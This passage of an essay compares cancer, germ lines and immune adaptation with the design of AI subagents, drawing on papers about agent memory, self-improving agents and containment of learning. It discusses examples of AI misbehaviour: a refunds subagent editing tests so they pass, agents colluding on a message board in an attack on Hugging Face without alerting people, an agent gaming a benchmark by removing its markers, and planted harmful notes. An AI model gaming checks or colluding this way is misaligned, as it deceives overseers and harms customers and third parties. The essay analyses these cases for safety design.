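*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers a rival explanation of defection based on a different theory of cancer. It treats anything that keeps some condition near a preferred value as an agent with a goal, and calls the size of the largest goal an agent can pursue its cognitive light cone. A single cell regulates conditions such as its own acidity and food supply. Connected cells can pursue much larger goals. For example, if an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses a leg, its cells rebuild it and stop when the shape is right.

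On this theory, cells cooperate because they exchange signals, many of them electrical, through channels called gap junctions. Cancer begins when a cell loses this connection. It then returns to the goals of a single-celled organism, such as multiplying and moving, and treats the rest of the body as part of its surroundings. Lyons and colleagues write that cancer cells are no more selfish than others: "they just have smaller selves". The remedy is to reconnect them. The preprint cites experiments in which changing cells' electrical signals prevented tumours, reduced their growth or reversed them. It also notes that physical barriers between cells can promote tumours without any earlier genetic change.

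Lyons and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They describe misalignment as an externality, which in economics is a cost that falls on someone who did not agree to it. They define it as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its light cone, so the agent cannot regulate it. Alignment then depends on extending light cones across agents that affect one another. Their proposals include market mechanisms, because prices can make other people respond to one person's problem. If someone's bread goes mouldy, they buy another loaf, which raises the price slightly, and other people buy less bread without knowing about the mouldy loaf.

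This diagnosis is attractive because it addresses the subagent's goal, which a ban on copying leaves unchanged. The refunds subagent edits the tests because its goal is only to make them pass. If customers' failed refunds counted as failures of its own task, editing the tests would no longer achieve its goal. The July incident gives this idea some support. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some saw no way to do it. If OpenAI had let agents report an impossible task and counted a correct report as a success, some of them might have reported the problem and stopped. But others reasoned that reporting was not their task, and none of them looked for a way to do it.

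Disconnection adds to selection as an explanation of cancer more than it replaces it. Lyons and colleagues accept that a mutation can cause a cell to disconnect. Selection among cell lineages is still needed to explain why that cell's descendants outgrow their neighbours, and why mutations in certain genes are so much more common in the oesophagus than expected by chance. The preprint also acknowledges that cancer cells communicate and cooperate with one another. If they do, a tumour may pursue goals larger than a single cell's, and it is harmful because those goals are not the body's.

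The agents' message board raises the same difficulty for AI. When agents joined it, their goals expanded from their own tasks to projects that served hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chances for the group. By the preprint's measure their light cones had grown, yet they did more damage together than they could have done alone. Lyons and colleagues could reply that the agents still treated Hugging Face as part of the outside world, the way a cancer cell treats the rest of the body. That is a fair answer, but it means that the size of an agent's goals is a poor guide to its alignment, and that a developer has to decide whom the agents should be connected to.

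Better information would not be enough either, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. According to the preprint, signals work in a body because a cell cannot tell a neighbour's stress from its own, and so acts to relieve it. But a subagent that reads a customer's complaint can tell whose problem it is, and may ignore it. Signals that agents could not question would also be risky, because any agent able to send false ones could steer the rest. The agents in July had begun to sign their messages for that reason.

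A market would also give the subagent a new number to manipulate. If the shop charged the refunds subagent for every complaint, it could reduce those charges either by handling refunds correctly or by making the complaint form harder to find.

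## What is lost when the parts cannot adapt

A subagent that cannot copy itself, start other subagents or change its weights also cannot adjust to conditions its developer did not foresee. An animal that sets aside its germ line early gives up much less adaptability for its protection, because many of its somatic cells can still multiply, and some can learn, for as long as the animal lives.

### Adaptable cells in bodies

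Most nerve cells never divide after they form, but the brain keeps learning, mainly by strengthening and weakening the connections between its cells. When someone learns to ride a bicycle, these connections change, but the rider's children do not inherit the change. No nerve cell gains descendants either, so learning gives no cell lineage a chance to outgrow its neighbours.

B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies, adapt in a riskier way. An antibody is a protein that binds to a foreign molecule, such as one on the surface of a virus, and each B cell carries its own version as a receptor. After an infection, B cells improve their antibodies in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen:

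1. A few B cells whose receptors fit the foreign molecule start the centre. They divide every 6 to 12 hours and number about 1,500 by day 7, according to *System-Level Scenarios for the Elucidation of T Cell-Mediated Germinal Center B Cell*.
2. In the part of the centre called the dark zone, the cells keep dividing while an enzyme called AID causes mutations in their antibody genes.
3. The cells move to the light zone, where other cells hold samples of the foreign molecule. B cells compete there to bind it and to get survival signals from helper T cells.
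4. Most cells with poorly fitting receptors die. Some of the best return to the dark zone for another round, and others become plasma cells, which release antibodies, or memory cells, which respond to later infections.

Antibody sequences mutate at an extremely high rate. *Role of framework mutations and antibody flexibility*, a modelling study that takes its rates from experiments, uses 0.20 mutations per sequence per division, with two divisions in each round. A sequence therefore has about a 36% chance of mutating at least once per round. *Multiscale affinity maturation simulations to elicit broadly neutralizing antibodies against HIV* uses a rate of about 0.14, which makes the chance about 26%.

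Few of these mutations help. If 1,000 sequences go through one division in the first model, about 200 mutate, and about 170 of those mutations fall in the regions that bind the target. Of the 170, about 85 kill the cell, 51 change nothing and 34 change how well the antibody binds, usually for the worse. The method still works because the cells divide quickly and the unsuccessful ones die.

B cells are somatic, so their improved antibody genes never reach an egg or sperm. A mother's antibodies can protect her baby for some months, but the baby's own B cells start with unimproved genes.

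The adaptation of immune cells can lead to lymphoma, a cancer of those cells. AID works by damaging DNA, as *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor* describes, and it acts in some of the fastest-dividing cells in the body. If it damages a gene that controls growth instead of an antibody gene, the cell may multiply without limit. The review *Germinal center‐derived lymphomas* covers the cancers that arise from these cells.

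The body limits this risk in several ways, none of which come from the germ line. AID acts mainly on antibody genes, a B cell dies unless it wins the competition, and the centre eventually breaks up. B cells also rarely move between centres, according to *The germinal center antibody response in health and disease*. Each centre therefore improves its antibodies independently, which probably keeps the immune system targeting several parts of a virus at once.

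Plants can pass on useful somatic changes, because mutations in their growing tips can reach the flowers. *Oak genome reveals facets of long lifespan* compared branches that one oak had started at ages 15, 47 and 85, and found 46 somatic mutations. *Genetic diversity within a tree and alternative indexes for different evolutionary effects* explains that such mutations can make branches differ in their defence chemicals, which may reduce the harm from herbivores and disease.

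Growers have made use of somatic mutations too. *Somatic mutations during rapid clonal domestication of Populus alba var. pyramidalis* says they contributed to the origin of nectarines, less acidic oranges and modern grape varieties. It also reports the opposing view that most somatic mutations are harmful and contribute to ageing in plants. Stress can raise a plant's mutation rate, but the review *Climate change and plant genomic plasticity* notes that nobody has systematically tested whether this helps the plant adapt. If some plants separate their germ line early, as Lanfear argues, it is also uncertain how many somatic mutations reach the seeds.

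Learning, multiplying and passing on changes are therefore separate abilities, and bodies allow them in different combinations:

| Cell | Adapts during the body's life | Multiplies | Passes changes to offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | Yes, by changing its connections | Almost never | No |
| B cell | Yes, by mutation and selection | Yes | No |
| Skin stem cell | Not in a way that serves the body | Yes | No |
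| Plant stem cell | Sometimes, by mutation and selection | Yes | Sometimes |

A germ line controls only the last column, whereas the rule proposed for AI would restrict all three abilities.

### Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation

How much a system loses from a ban on learning depends partly on how else it could adapt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways of adapting in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses between two actions, a and b. In every generation the environment rewards the same action for everyone, a with probability p and b otherwise. Only individuals that chose the rewarded action leave offspring. A lineage's behaviour, f, is the fraction of its members that choose a.

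If p is 0.8, a lineage whose members all chose a would do well in most generations, but would die out the first time the environment rewarded b. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has f equal to p, so 80% of its members choose a. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses through any other behaviour its growth regret:

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is also the formula for relative entropy, which in information theory measures the loss from acting on one set of probabilities when another is correct. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the regret is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19 per generation. After ten generations, a lineage with this behaviour is typically about 15% as large as one with the best behaviour.

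The model then changes p permanently. A small share of the population happens to have the new best behaviour already, and the rest still have the old one. The population can adapt in three ways:

- Darwinian evolution: behaviours stay fixed, and the population improves only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
- Lamarckian evolution: the badly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
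- Agent-directed evolution: before learning, the lineage also tries n variants of its behaviour, and an outside evaluator keeps the best. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. The population's regret takes an average of 145 generations to fall to 1% of its starting value under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution, and 6.2 under agent-directed evolution with one variant per generation, or 3.9 with ten.

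Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out so rare. The model has no mutation, so if no individual had the new best behaviour, selection could never produce it. Similarly, if none of the developer's existing versions suits the new conditions, frozen subagents can't adapt until the developer makes a new one.

This ranking requires learning to be fast enough. If Δ is the regret of the old behaviour under the new conditions, the condition is

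λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example Δ is about 0.081, so λ must be above 0.078. Slower learning eventually falls behind selection because it reduces the well-adapted lineage's advantage without quickly closing the gap itself. But even with λ at 0.05, the learners would reach the 1% mark in about 45 generations, well ahead of Darwinian evolution. The ranking of average times is also guaranteed only for targets that are strict enough.

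Searching more always speeds up adaptation in the model, but the lineage can adapt to the wrong thing. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator compares variants with 0.3. A lineage that starts at 0.4 has a regret of 0.08, which rises to 0.19 as it approaches 0.3, so it would have done better not to adapt. Trying ten variants per generation instead of one brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its score with the evaluator keeps improving.

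Natural selection can still correct the population, because a lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the one that follows the evaluator. This is slow if the evaluator's error is small, and it works only if some individuals still have the right behaviour. A central update that replaces every running instance may leave none with that behaviour, unless the developer has kept an older version.

Lo and Zhao assume that learners always move straight towards their target and that no individual cheats. Their model therefore estimates what is lost when behaviour is fixed, but not how much misdirected learning or cheating this prevents.

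### Frozen agents with and without memory

Suppose the refunds subagent works out how the new payment provider formats its error messages. If its weights are frozen and the developer keeps nothing from the job, the next instance has to work this out again. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost by starting afresh like this. They gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings. The tasks within each setting had much in common, so experience with one could help with the next.

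Some agents had records of earlier attempts in their context, and others learned by reinforcement learning, which changed a small set of added weights. The experimenters scored 16 attempts at each task before letting the agent learn from any of them. The table shows the average success rates for the memory method that did best overall:

| Setting | Frozen, no memory | Weight updates only | Memory only | Both |
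|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a software library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through a set of apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Memory alone therefore produced about 90% of the improvement agents made with both methods, while weight updates alone produced about 36%. The 2.2-point gap between memory alone and both methods may be partly chance, because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Weight updates also did not always improve results. With a different training method, in which the model learned from its own answers after seeing extra information, the average fell to 27.1%.

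Memory did less well on database queries, where it recovered only about half of the improvement. As agents gained experience, they more often submitted a repaired query without first running any query on the database. They knew the database well enough to skip exploring it, but they also skipped checking their answer to the task at hand. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the agents started checking their answers again.

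Larger models also benefit from memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested frozen models on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Every agent could search about 700 policy documents, but only some could store lessons after a conversation and look them up later. When the only feedback was whether the agent had succeeded, Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times as high with memory as without it. When the feedback also included the correct actions after each failure, it was 2.6 times as high. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

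These gains probably overstate how well memory helps with new work, because each task came up four times and an agent could improve just by remembering the answer. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that simply leaving past experience in the context worked better than systems designed to manage memory.

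Memory is less reliable when the tasks have little in common. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) had a small model learn tool use, financial questions and biology, in that order. A method that repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions raised its financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Only one of the eight methods finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. That method updated the model's weights while keeping the model close to its previous version. When facts changed over time, reinforcement learning adapted best, although unreliable rewards could teach the model the wrong things.

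The two comparisons differ in what the agents had to remember. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept each agent in one setting and let it read past attempts, while in the other comparison the rewritten instructions had to cover three unrelated subjects. Subagents that keep doing the same kind of work are closer to the first case, so memory is likely to recover more of the loss for them.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), a position paper, argues that notes cannot replace lasting changes to the weights. It cites evidence that models effectively use only about 20,000 tokens of context, even when they can accept 128,000. However, notes make subagents easier to restrain, because a developer can read and delete a single note but can usually undo a weight update only as a whole.

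Frozen agents with memory are still far from dependable. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested them on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Letting agents revise failed work after feedback raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems tested. An agent that fails one level cannot attempt the next, so these scores reflect the difficulty of the work as well as how much the agents learned.

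Banning weight updates seems to reduce performance fairly little if subagents can keep notes, at least when their tasks are similar. Banning notes as well would reduce it much more, giving up the 20 points that memory added in the first experiment. But the notes that recover most of the loss are also an inheritance route, and can carry a habit of cheating from one job to the next.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

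An agent can also improve without new weights if it rewrites the program around its model, which determines its tools, its instructions and the order of its work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this. It starts from one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
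2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt further tasks.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of real software problems from SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed frozen, so everything the agents passed on was in their code. The new code also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the software problems and the best later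 agent solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to the other agents, which could not modify anything themselves. Scores improved at first but soon levelled off. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what is lost when only a central process can make changes. It probably overstates the loss, because the central agent was the simplest one and never improved, whereas a developer could use a better one.

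Keeping the archive mattered too. In a version that kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full version, some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have excluded them.

The method is slow and expensive, and one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes related systems developed since then. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes account of how well an agent's descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task.

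The Darwin Gödel Machine meets Lewontin's three conditions, since its agents differ, their offspring inherit their code, and agents with higher scores have more offspring. Zhang and colleagues ran it in an isolated environment, kept a record of every agent's ancestry and found no sign of malicious behaviour. But an agent could still score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. Lo and Zhao point to a descendant that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. Their model predicts that faster search against a flawed test can find such shortcuts sooner.

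### Local learning with central limits

A germinal centre lets cells change quickly but limits where the changes can spread and how long the competition lasts. Developers could give subagents similarly limited freedom. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent with a small set of temporary weights that change as it works, while its main weights stay fixed. If the developer deletes the temporary weights after each job, the refunds subagent can learn the payment provider's error messages on its first task and use that knowledge on its second, but the subagent for the next job starts without it.

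The subagent could also learn during its first task to edit tests, and keep doing so until the job ends. Deleting what it learned protects only later jobs, much as a germ line protects only later generations, and only if the developer keeps the job's records out of training. How long the learning lasts also affects how useful it is. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method that reset the model's weights after every input did little to help it learn new tasks.

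A developer could instead keep what subagents learn but restrict which tasks can use it. A coding agent might learn a rule from one family of bugs that misleads it on another, so *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) proposes controlling which tasks can retrieve each rule. The rule can still help where it was learned, and a bad rule does less damage, but a rule that would have helped with other tasks may be unavailable to them.

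Agents can also screen what they accept from one another. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), frozen agents on separate devices score each note by its value relative to its size, then use the score to decide which notes to keep, share and accept from others. In tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks that planted harmful notes from 75% to zero, though attackers who knew how the score worked might succeed more often.

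A stricter arrangement adopts local changes centrally, and only after checking them. In a mild version, the memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested, agents save lessons only after a conversation ends, and automatic checks reject malicious or worthless ones before other agents can read them. An agent that knows only that it failed may record what to avoid, but not an untested remedy. *Position* (2026), which argues for modular memory, would add a slower stage in which the system builds well-tried experience into the weights.

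Central checks delay the use of new lessons. Suppose a lesson raises a subagent's success rate from 30% to 50% over the next 100 tasks. If the subagent uses it at once, it completes an average of 20 more tasks than it would have without the lesson. If approval comes only after the 60th task, the average gain falls to eight.

Central adoption also increases the effect of each change, good or bad. Suppose 100 agents each discover one change, and ten of the changes are harmful. If every agent uses only its own discovery, ten agents are worse off. Now suppose a central test catches nine of the ten harmful changes, and every agent adopts whatever passes. The one harmful change it misses then affects all 100 agents. They also share the 90 useful changes, so they may still do better overall, but changes that spread to every agent may need a stricter test than changes that stay with one.

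| Design | Speed | Local fit | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, nothing kept | Slowest: adapts only when the developer makes a new version | Only what the developer planned for | Blocks inheritance from the job, but not cheating during it |
| Learning that expires with the job | Fast during the job, then lost | Good | Protects later jobs if the developer also discards the records |
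| Lasting notes for similar tasks only | Fast, and later jobs benefit | Good, but useful lessons may not spread | A bad habit can last, though only in that kind of work |
| Central adoption after testing | Delayed by the tests | Weaker, if one version has to suit every agent | Depends on the tests, because any fault they miss spreads widely |
| Unchecked changes to each agent's weights | Fast and lasting | Good | Weakest: nothing outside the agent screens what it learns |

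A developer can combine these designs. The ten subagents could learn freely during the job and lose their temporary weights at the end, while the developer tests a few of their lessons for the next version. Because the refunds subagent can edit the shop's own tests, they would be a poor way to choose those lessons. The developer would need tests that the subagents cannot see or change, and evidence from outside the job, such as whether customers received their refunds.
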